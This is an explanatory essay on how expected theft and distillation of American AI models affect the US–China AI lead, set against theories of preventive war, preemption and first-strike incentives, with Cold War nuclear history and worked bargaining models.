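# Expected theft of AI models and the pressure to act early: preventive attack, first strikes and short-lived capabilities

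## What is a perishable AI lead, and how could theft end it?

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Such a lead is perishable, meaning that its holder expects to lose it within a foreseeable time, either because the rival catches up through its own work or because the rival steals the leader's systems. Discussions of what a government should do with a perishable lead often borrow the phrase "use it or lose it" from nuclear strategy, where it once described missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground if their owner waited to launch them. Applied to AI, the phrase conflates three separate pressures to act early. A state may fear that its relative power is about to fall, fear that the other side will strike first, or hold a capability that will soon stop working. Expected theft affects each pressure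 differently, and a policy that relieves one can leave the others unchanged.

The leader is the state whose developers have the strongest AI systems, currently the United States, and the rival is the state trying to catch up, currently China.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called the model weights. A training program adjusts these numbers over weeks or months, on many thousands of specialised chips, until the system predicts text and carries out tasks well. The finished weights are large files, but they fit on ordinary storage drives. Anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the system without paying for the training. The owner keeps its own copy and can still use it.

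Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The strongest American models are closed, meaning their weights stay on servers the developer controls and customers send questions and receive answers through an interface. The developer can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy. Although a stolen copy keeps the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

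Chips are the first thing the thief may lack. One copy of a large model runs on one or a few servers, but running thousands at once, for intelligence analysis or AI research, takes data centers, and China is short of the best chips to fill them. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models (also known as Z.ai), had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Running many copies of a stolen model would draw on the same limited supply of chips.

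The thief also lacks the methods for building the next model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the files reveal a model's architecture (the layout of its computations) but little else about how the developer made it. The choice of training data, the order of the training steps and the records of failed experiments are kept elsewhere, partly in documents and partly in the heads of staff. Banerjee allows two exceptions. If the developer trained the model on internal papers, the thief could question the model about them. And an intruder skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too. Banerjee reports writing the post in little more than an hour, so these are possibilities rather than findings.

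Stolen weights therefore give the rival a level of capability but no means of keeping pace. The copied model stays as it is while its owner trains a successor, and the gap reopens unless the rival steals again. The exception is a model that speeds up AI research, where a single theft could do lasting damage to a lead. Banerjee imagines a system that a company uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research in the same way and might then overtake. The factor of five is hypothetical, and a country short of chips would benefit less than the owner because experiments also need chips.

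### Distillation and stolen research

Most of what American officials called theft in 2026 was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The copier opens accounts with the leader's developer, sends its model a great many questions and uses the answers as training material. The copier doesn't obtain the original model's weights, but trains a different model to imitate it, at least on the kinds of question the copier asked. Developers commonly use the technique on their own models too, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large one.

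In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and through premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and credited it with much shorter development times. Distillation also reduces the computing power,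 electricity and basic research that a developer needs, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

It is harder to say how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies assert that it is central, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some of their details are inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only at the end of September 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their gains to distillation, and PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander". Distillation may also have limits. When the British and American government institutes that test AI jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, they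 found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggested that reliance on distillation may be the reason.

A rival that steals research secrets can learn how the leader trains its models and build its own, including the next one, if it has the chips. These secrets leak through people as much as through computer networks. In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to AI companies that weights were an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party. The senators also asked how the companies vet staff with privileged access and detect insider threats, and whether the companies could protect "other sensitive" insights besides the weights (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

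The public knows very little about thefts of model weights. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, by Alper of Reuters, which saw the letters, contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known cases of stolen weights. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

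The short public record of model thefts is weak evidence that models are safe, because a state that stole one would have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee notes that exposure would harm the thief's diplomatic relations, and that an owner could recognise its model if the thief offered it to the public, for example by typing a secret phrase to which the developer had trained it to respond. A thief could avoid that test by running the model only on government machines. American politicians who expect theft therefore reason from the value of the weights and the rival's motivation, because they have no known rate of past thefts to go by.

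### How long the lead lasts without theft

How much theft matters depends on how much it shortens a lead, and America's AI lead over China was already short. The most careful measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing America with China, since the top-ranked open models have mostly been Chinese.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made one such measurement in May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, slightly wider than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Under a stricter definition of catching up, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older closed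 model's, the gap was six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers could not have prepared for, and because the leading American companies do not always release their best models.

In July 2026 AISI reported tests of two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on cyber skills alone. It gave them 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out an attack over many steps. One of the networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks it got as far as a model almost seven months older, but AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. AISI had measured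 lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber had narrowed. It adds that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later estimates differ on whether the lead is shrinking or growing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China argued in a joint report in November that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months before. Five months is close to six, though, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Tom's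 Hardware thought the general gap of three to six months could grow to nine if chip controls and defences against distillation held. On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. Inc. Russia relays an American government estimate from April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

These figures measure different things, so their average would mean little, but together they suggest that a new American model stays ahead for three to nine months. The overall lead can hold steady for years, even as each model's advantage runs out, because the leader keeps releasing better models.

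Suppose the rival would match a given model *T* months after the leader finished it, without access to the weights. If it instead steals the weights after *s* months and needs *d* more months to get the copy running at a useful scale, the theft shortens the leader's sole possession of that capability by *T* − *s* − *d* months, or not at all if the result is negative. With *T* at six months, *s* at two and *d* at one, the leader loses three months out of six. With *T* at four, *s* at three and *d* at one, it loses nothing. Banerjee makes the same point about price, arguing that stolen weights are not worth much more than what anyone can download if open models are only a couple of months behind.

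If the agencies are right, distillation was already happening at industrial scale when these lags were measured, so the lags show how fast rivals catch up without stolen weights, but not how fast they would catch up without any copying. Measures that slow the rival's own progress raise *T*, which leaves more of the lead for a thief to take. If the gap really grew to nine months, the theft in the first example would shorten the lead by six months instead of three. A chip shortage raises *T* but also raises *d*, which has the opposite effect.

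How governments see the lead may matter more than any of these measurements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that perceived threat drives the worry more than test scores do. A government that believes it is about to lose its lead will feel pressure to act, whether or not the belief is right.

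### Three pressures to act early

The preventive motive is a state's reason to attack now when it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. The political scientist Jack Levy gave the standard account in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). A state whose military power is declining against that of a rising adversary fears that the adversary may use its new strength to demand concessions or fight a later war on better terms, and fighting now looks less bad than either. The adversary need not be planning an attack, and it may well prefer peace while it grows. The bargaining theory of war addresses why the two sides do not simply strike a bargain. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), describes the same situation in terms of windows. A state faces a window of opportunity when its chance to attack successfully is fading, and a window of vulnerability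 when its ability to defend itself is about to get worse. An AI leader's window of opportunity would close as its rival caught up.

A state strikes preemptively because it thinks the enemy may be about to strike, and because landing the first blow brings a military advantage, such as destroying aircraft before they take off. Levy distinguishes preemption, which aims to forestall the use of forces the enemy already has, from prevention, which aims to forestall the growth of forces the enemy does not have yet. Van Evera likewise treats first-move advantages and windows as separate causes of war. An advantage in striking first gives both sides a reason to attack, and each knows that the other has it, whereas a closing window gives only the declining side a reason to attack, because the rising side gains by waiting.

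An exploitation window is the period in which a capability still works. For example, a hidden flaw in widely used software might let an intelligence service into a rival's networks. Once the software's maker repairs the flaw, the service's tool for exploiting it is worth little, whether or not it was ever used. The service therefore feels pressure to use the tool soon, even if it fears no attack and expects no change in the overall balance of power. This differs from Van Evera's windows, which close because the balance of power between two states shifts, not because a particular tool expires. The pressure also need not lead to war, since the tool may be used for quiet spying.

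To tell the three apart, suppose the leader had a guarantee that its rival would not attack for a year. Preemptive pressure would disappear for that year, but the preventive motive would remain because the rival would keep growing stronger. The owner of the software flaw would have as much reason to hurry as before.

Governments do confuse these terms, and the best-known case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush's administration had made "preemption" a doctrine in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, and people used the word for the war in public debate. Preemption usually means striking an enemy that is about to attack, but the strategy argued that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to new kinds of enemy. In his ultimatum to Saddam Hussein on 17 March 2003, Bush said that "in one year, or five years" Iraq's power to do harm would have multiplied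 many times over, and that the United States chose to meet the threat before then. That is a preventive argument, and Levy, like most scholars of the subject, calls it that. A guarantee that Iraq would not attack in 2003 would not have answered it. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so the growth in power that Bush went to war to prevent was not under way.

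## When does an expected loss of power give a state a reason to attack?

States often watch a rival grow stronger without going to war. Levy's *Preventive War* mentions that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. An expected loss of power is therefore not enough to explain an attack, and theorists of preventive war have tried to work out what other conditions are needed.

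### What makes the motive stronger or weaker

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* argues that the strength of a state's preventive motive depends on four expectations: how fast its military power will decline relative to its rival's, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely it is to win a war now with acceptable losses. Because the decline is relative, a state whose forces are growing can still have this motive if its rival's are growing faster.

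In the later essay, Levy gives two reasons why the rate of decline matters. Leaders rarely know how far a rival will eventually rise, and they treat a fast rise as a sign of a large one. A fast rise also leaves less time to build weapons, find allies or reach a settlement, which are the usual ways of coping with decline.

The future looks worse to a state the further it expects to fall behind and the longer it expects to stay there. Britain in the mid-1930s expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and Levy calls this the critical reason for appeasement. A small shift in power can also matter a great deal if it takes a rival across a threshold, and the clearest example is getting a first nuclear weapon. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, although neither country was about to overtake Israel.

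Leaders can accept being weaker if they think a later war is unlikely, but if they think it is certain, they only have to decide when to fight. The younger Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, said in 1912, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better."

Weak states often have the most to fear from waiting, but they rarely start preventive wars because they are unlikely to win now. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the main exception. Levy points out that a state strong enough to crush its rival at any time also has little reason to hurry, because it faces no near-term threat.

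These hypotheses suggest when leaders will find decline frightening, but they don't explain why two states that both foresee the decline don't negotiate. War destroys things both states value, so a deal that reflected the likely result of a war, without the destruction, should leave both better off.

### Why the rival cannot buy the leader off

Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a declining state may attack because the rising state can't make a promise that the declining state would believe. Suppose the leader is stronger today and the rival will be stronger tomorrow. To avoid a war today, the rival must offer the leader a deal worth at least as much as the leader expects from fighting. The most the rival can hand over now is everything the two states currently dispute. If that isn't enough, it has to promise further concessions for later years.

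Once the rival is stronger, it could do better in a war than it could today, so it can threaten one and demand a new division of whatever the two states dispute. No court or police force stands above them to enforce the old division. Political scientists call the rival's inability to bind itself a commitment problem. The leading state can foresee the new demand, so it counts only the concessions that the rival will still have reason to make once it is strong. If those concessions and the ones the rival can make today are together worth less to the leading state than a war today, it attacks.

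In this account, neither state is unusually aggressive, and the two agree about their chances in a war and understand each other's aims. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a lot of leverage over American policy.

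The leader also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to larger demands, the rival would gain nothing by making them, and the leader would have no reason to attack today. But both states know that once the balance of power has shifted, the leader will be better off giving in than fighting.

In a numerical example, the two states dispute a stake that gives whoever holds it a benefit of 1 each period. A benefit next period is worth 0.9 times the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.9), so holding the stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake forever. The leader's chance of winning is 0.8 now and 0.5 from next period on, and fighting reduces its payoff by *c* whether the war happens now or later.

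If the leader fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − *c*, or 8 − *c*. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this period is the entire stake, worth 1. From next period on, a war would be worth 5 − *c* to the leader, so the rival concedes just that much to prevent one. If *c* is above 5, the rival concedes nothing, because the leader would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 5 − *c*), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

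The leader is better off fighting whenever *c* is below 7. With *c* at 2, war is worth 6 to the leader and peace at most 3.7. With *c* at 6, war is worth 2 and peace only 1, because from the next period on the leader could no longer credibly threaten to fight and the rival would take everything. War can therefore be rational for the leader even if the losses from fighting exceed half the value of the disputed prize.

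If the leader's chance of winning falls only to 0.78, war is still worth 8 − *c*, but peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 7.8 − *c*). That is 8.02 when *c* = 0, and peace remains better than war for every higher value of *c*.

| Leader's chance next period | Cost of war to the leader | Value of war now | Value of peace, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 6 | 3.7 | War |
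| 0.50 | 6 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 0.50 | 8 | 0 | 1 | Peace |
| 0.78 | 0 | 8 | 8.02 | Peace |
| 0.78 | 2 | 6 | 6.22 | Peace |

The size of the shift matters much more here than the cost of war. If war cost nothing, the leader would attack once it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 0.78. If it cost 7, the threshold would be 0.70. The difference is small because a high cost discourages the leader from attacking now, but also weakens its threat to fight later and so reduces what the rival will concede.

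Fearon expresses the condition for war as δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the cost of war and δ is the discount factor. With the example's numbers, the condition holds at any cost below 25, a limit higher than the value of the stake. The formula is wrong at high costs because it allows the rival to demand more than the whole stake. The example therefore keeps the leader's later payoff from falling below zero, which lowers the limit to 7.

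The speed of the decline matters because the rival can make new concessions in every period. Suppose war costs 3 and the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in six steps of 0.05 instead of all at once. War now is worth 5. Peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (7.5 − 3), or 5.05, so the leader waits. Peace is also worth more than war at each later step. The leader ends up as weak as in the first version of the example, but it never loses more in one period than the rival can make up for in that period.

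Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a general rule. Let *B* be the value of the whole stake, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and the declining state could each expect from fighting. Bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

War comes when the rising state's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next by more than the two states together would save by not fighting. Powell shows that the same rule covers coups, civil wars and other disputes in which one party is only temporarily strong.

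### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that the rival concedes everything this period, which favours peace, and that it holds all the bargaining power afterwards, which favours war. The second assumption makes a large difference. Powell's rule instead lets the rival credibly promise everything beyond what it could win by fighting. Suppose war costs the rival the same amount *c* as it costs the leader. From next period on, the rival could expect 5 − *c* from a war, so it could promise the leader the remaining 5 + *c*. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (5 + *c*) to the leader. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is still large enough to cause a war, but only if *c* is fairly low, below about 1.3.

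Both versions assume that a war settles the matter permanently. Silverstone (2016), in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, argues that this assumption is the weak point in the case for preventive war, because a defeated rival usually recovers and wants revenge, and other states may join it. His main example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who turned down preventive wars that his generals expected to win. In 1875 the elder Moltke, uncle of the one quoted above, calculated that army reform would give France 144,000 more soldiers. He expected France to be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and thought that 100,000 more Germans would die if they fought it then than if they fought soon. Bismarck agreed that Germany's position was getting worse. But talk of war alone had alarmed the British government so much that it explored an alliance with Russia, and he concluded that an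 attack would unite Europe against Germany. In 1887 he refused a similar proposal to attack Russia.

The example can be extended to cover this objection. Suppose war costs 1. If victory is permanent, war is worth 7 and peace at most 4.6. Now suppose victory gives the leader the stake for only five periods. After that, the rival has recovered, the chances are even, and the leader again gets just enough that it prefers not to fight. War is then worth about 4.2, and peace is the better choice. Levy makes the same point about limited strikes, such as air raids on a reactor. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, the gain may not justify the risk.

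In the example, the shift in power also happens on its own, whereas real states can influence it. Fearon notes that a rising state may have a reason to give up some of its new strength, or to let the declining state gain too, since this could save it from attack. Similarly, European powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries let others take territory to balance their own gains. This works only if states can transfer the source of the new strength, which is possible with land but not with a faster rate of economic growth.

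A state that could gain power may also decide not to. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on Political Violence at a Glance, discusses an article by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on which shifts in power are large and rapid enough to create a serious danger of war. Economic growth seldom produces such shifts, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large, rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Dangerous shifts tend to come from a military programme that the rising state has chosen to start, such as one to build nuclear weapons. If the leading state can see such a programme, its threat to attack may deter the rival from starting one. The danger is greatest when the rival might succeed in secret, because the leading state then has to act on suspicion and may attack a country that has no programme.

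### The American atomic monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and espionage shortened that monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

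American officials knew their nuclear monopoly would end, but they disagreed about when. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it might last as long as twenty years, while many of the scientists expected about five. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950. The case therefore shows how a state behaved when it expected to lose its lead, but not how it would have behaved if it had expected the theft.

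Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its lead in atomic weapons while it lasted. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The idea of preventive war became widespread among military planners, according to Gentile, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed that their country should never strike first.

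Advocates of preventive war spoke more openly after the Soviet atomic test and the start of the Korean War. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. President Harry Truman said on the radio on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

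American government planners had a practical reason to reject a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, since they didn't expect to win quickly. The United States had nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948. Holloway recounts that in May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, but its monopoly had ended. In Levy's terms, the chance of winning at an acceptable cost was low while the Soviet Union had no bomb.

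The fullest official argument about preventive war is in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950. The diplomat Paul Nitze, who led the team that wrote it, considered war much more likely than he had the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. NSC-68 nevertheless rejected preventive war. It estimated that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. NSC-68 recommended a large military build-up instead, and the United States also developed the hydrogen bomb and strengthened its new alliance with western Europe.

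The theory fits these decisions fairly well. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly in a day, but American power declined relative to Soviet power over a decade or so, during which the United States could keep building. In mid-1950 Soviet bombers could have reached the United States only on one-way flights, and the other way to deliver a bomb was to smuggle it into a harbour on a merchant ship. This resembles the version of the example in which the leader's chance falls in small steps. These decisions are not a strong test of the theory, though, because moral objections, fear for western Europe and doubts about the bombs would each have led to the same decision.

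Using declassified records, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly widespread in the American government between 1945 and 1954, and that officials paid close attention to how the balance was about to change. They never adopted preventive war as a policy, but on his account the expected shifts still affected what they did. In the winter of 1950–51, when rearmament had barely begun, American leaders were anxious to keep the Korean War from spreading. By 1953 they had far more weapons and were readier to escalate. In a September 1953 memorandum, President Dwight Eisenhower asked whether a duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. At the end of 1954, his government's official security policy ruled out preventive war.

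Trachtenberg's findings suggest that a preventive motive can make a government bolder or more cautious in a dispute about something else, even when no preventive war follows. Once both sides had large nuclear arsenals, a preventive war with acceptable losses became even harder to imagine. Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts's judgement that the likelihood of preventive war was close to zero for most of the nuclear age, while preemption was considerably more likely.

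### Do states jump through windows?

Historians and political scientists disagree about how often the preventive motive leads to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest", a line that Fearon quotes as evidence that the motive is common. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* in 1984, after American hawks had warned for several years that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American ones in their silos. He found little support in history for the belief that states attack because the military balance is temporarily in their favour.

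Taylor and Lebow could both be right, because Taylor looked for the motives behind wars, while Lebow asked how many favourable moments for attack led to war. If there are far more such moments than wars, most wars could have a preventive motive even though most of the moments pass peacefully. Lebow's question is more useful for predicting what a state with a short-lived lead will do, because that state has a favourable moment that may or may not lead to war.

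Levy objects that Lebow's cases mostly involve states that had an advantage rather than states that feared losing one. A state that is ahead and expects to stay ahead has no preventive motive, so its failure to attack is little evidence of how strong that motive is in others. Germany's behaviour before the First World War illustrates the difference. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany could have fought France with little fear that Russia would help France, but it stayed at peace. In 1914 Russia was a more dangerous opponent, but German leaders expected it to be stronger still by 1917, when it would complete its army reforms and new railways, and they were willing to risk war.

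Even in 1914, the preventive motive was not the only cause of war. Fearon points out that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, and he concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to run a risk of war that arose from other causes. Levy says he knows of no war caused by the preventive motive alone. He prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, which can be one cause among several, rather than of preventive wars as a separate kind of war.

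### Do democracies behave differently?

Randall Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. He argued that declining democracies accommodate the rising state, form defensive alliances or build up their own strength, depending on whether the rising state is also a democracy. Authoritarian leaders in the same position have preferred war.

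Voters' dislike of starting wars may be part of the explanation. The American strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, thought in 1959 that the American public would support bold action only if it was very angry or very frightened, and that a rise in an adversary's capability was not frightening enough. Elected leaders also have a personal reason to wait. They are more likely than authoritarian leaders to lose office after losing a war, but if they do nothing, a successor may have to deal with the consequences of decline.

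Levy argues in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), his presidential address to the International Studies Association, that Schweller's claim is too strong. He accepts that democracies may be less likely than other states to choose preventive war, and thinks the idea deserves testing. But he cites research suggesting that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so the leaders of a declining democracy may be less cautious than Brodie supposed.

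Iraq is the obvious counterexample. The Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003), a paper that Silverstone presented three weeks before the invasion, said that a war there would be the first preventive war any democracy had fought. Schweller could answer that his argument concerns strong opponents, and that Iraq was far weaker than the United States. The Israeli air strikes of 1981 and 2007 don't contradict him either, because he counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths as wars. But because his claim covers only large wars against strong opponents, it doesn't rule out a limited strike by a democracy, for example on a single facility.

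Opinion surveys suggest that democratic restraint depends heavily on how people see the particular threat. In a poll before the Iraq war, 66 per cent of Americans preferred deterrence and 25 per cent preventive war. In November 2003, 76 per cent said the United States should not attack countries that pose no imminent threat. But the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports that support for preventive war rose sharply when researchers described a specific threat, and concludes that Americans have no general norm against it.

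## When does the fear of being struck first give a state a reason to attack?

Two states can end up at war even if their relative power is steady and neither wants to fight. This can happen when each suspects that the other may attack and each would do much better by attacking first. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, compared them to an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

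### How fear of attack can feed on itself

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a temptation to strike first, too weak to cause an attack by itself, could grow stronger as each side considered what the other feared and what the other thought it feared. He tested this with a simple game, which also appears in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

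In Schelling's game, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so two reliable players would not attack. Schelling then gave each side a known chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, because of irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war.

If that chance is 0.2 on each side, planning to wait is worth 0.64 and planning to attack is worth 0.4, so both sides wait. If it is 0.8 on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The threshold here is 0.5, and in general it is 1 − *h*, where *h* is both the gain from a successful surprise attack and the loss from suffering one. If *h* were 0.9, a chance of just over 0.1 would be enough to start a war.

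In this game, fears have either no effect or a decisive one, whereas Schelling had expected them to multiply. When both chances are below the threshold, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so fear doesn't build. When one side's chance is above the threshold, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks too. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) studies games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. Fearon cites Powell for the view that rational adversaries don't fall into a spiral of fear.

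Schelling thought nervous people would behave differently from calculating ones. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 0.1 plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. If both start at 0.1, each side's chance rises to 0.15 in response to the other's, then to 0.175, and eventually settles at 0.2. If each side adds four-fifths of the other's chance instead of half, both settle at 0.5. In this model, small fears do increase each other, and how much they grow depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other's alarm.

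Real governments probably fall between the two versions. Schelling pointed out that even an orderly government with cool-headed leaders makes decisions imperfectly in a crisis. The outcome can depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and whether a warning is a false alarm.

### Weapons that an enemy could destroy on the ground

In the 1950s, many Western politicians and writers believed that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible, since each side could devastate the other. Wohlstetter (1958) objected in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a country deters an attack only with the weapons that would survive it. He called the ability to retaliate with them a capability to strike second. A country with a large nuclear force could still lack this capability, because a single old bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground.

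The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. He also calculated from flying hours that, on average, about 4 per cent of America's strategic bombers were in the air, including those that carried no bombs. Many people had believed the figure was a third.

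Surviving the attack was only one of six hurdles he listed for a force meant to strike back. The force also had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy targets that might be sheltered. An attacker could study these hurdles for years and choose the moment when the force was weakest.

A government with such a force might have to "use it or lose it". If its radars reported an attack, it could launch at once, on a warning that might be false, or wait and perhaps have nothing left to launch. The enemy also had reasons to attack a vulnerable force, because it might win by destroying the weapons on the ground and could suspect that such exposed weapons were useful only for striking first. The same reasoning applies to anything a state would need in a war and could lose in the first hour, possibly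 including data centres.

Submarines eased this pressure because an enemy could not find them all at once. The first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960. A government with missiles at sea could wait to find out whether a warning was real, because it could still retaliate the next day. From 1962 the United States also put Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos, which only a very close explosion could destroy. Wohlstetter had warned against expecting miracles from either system. People had recently thought that ballistic missiles were safe on the ground simply because they were missiles.

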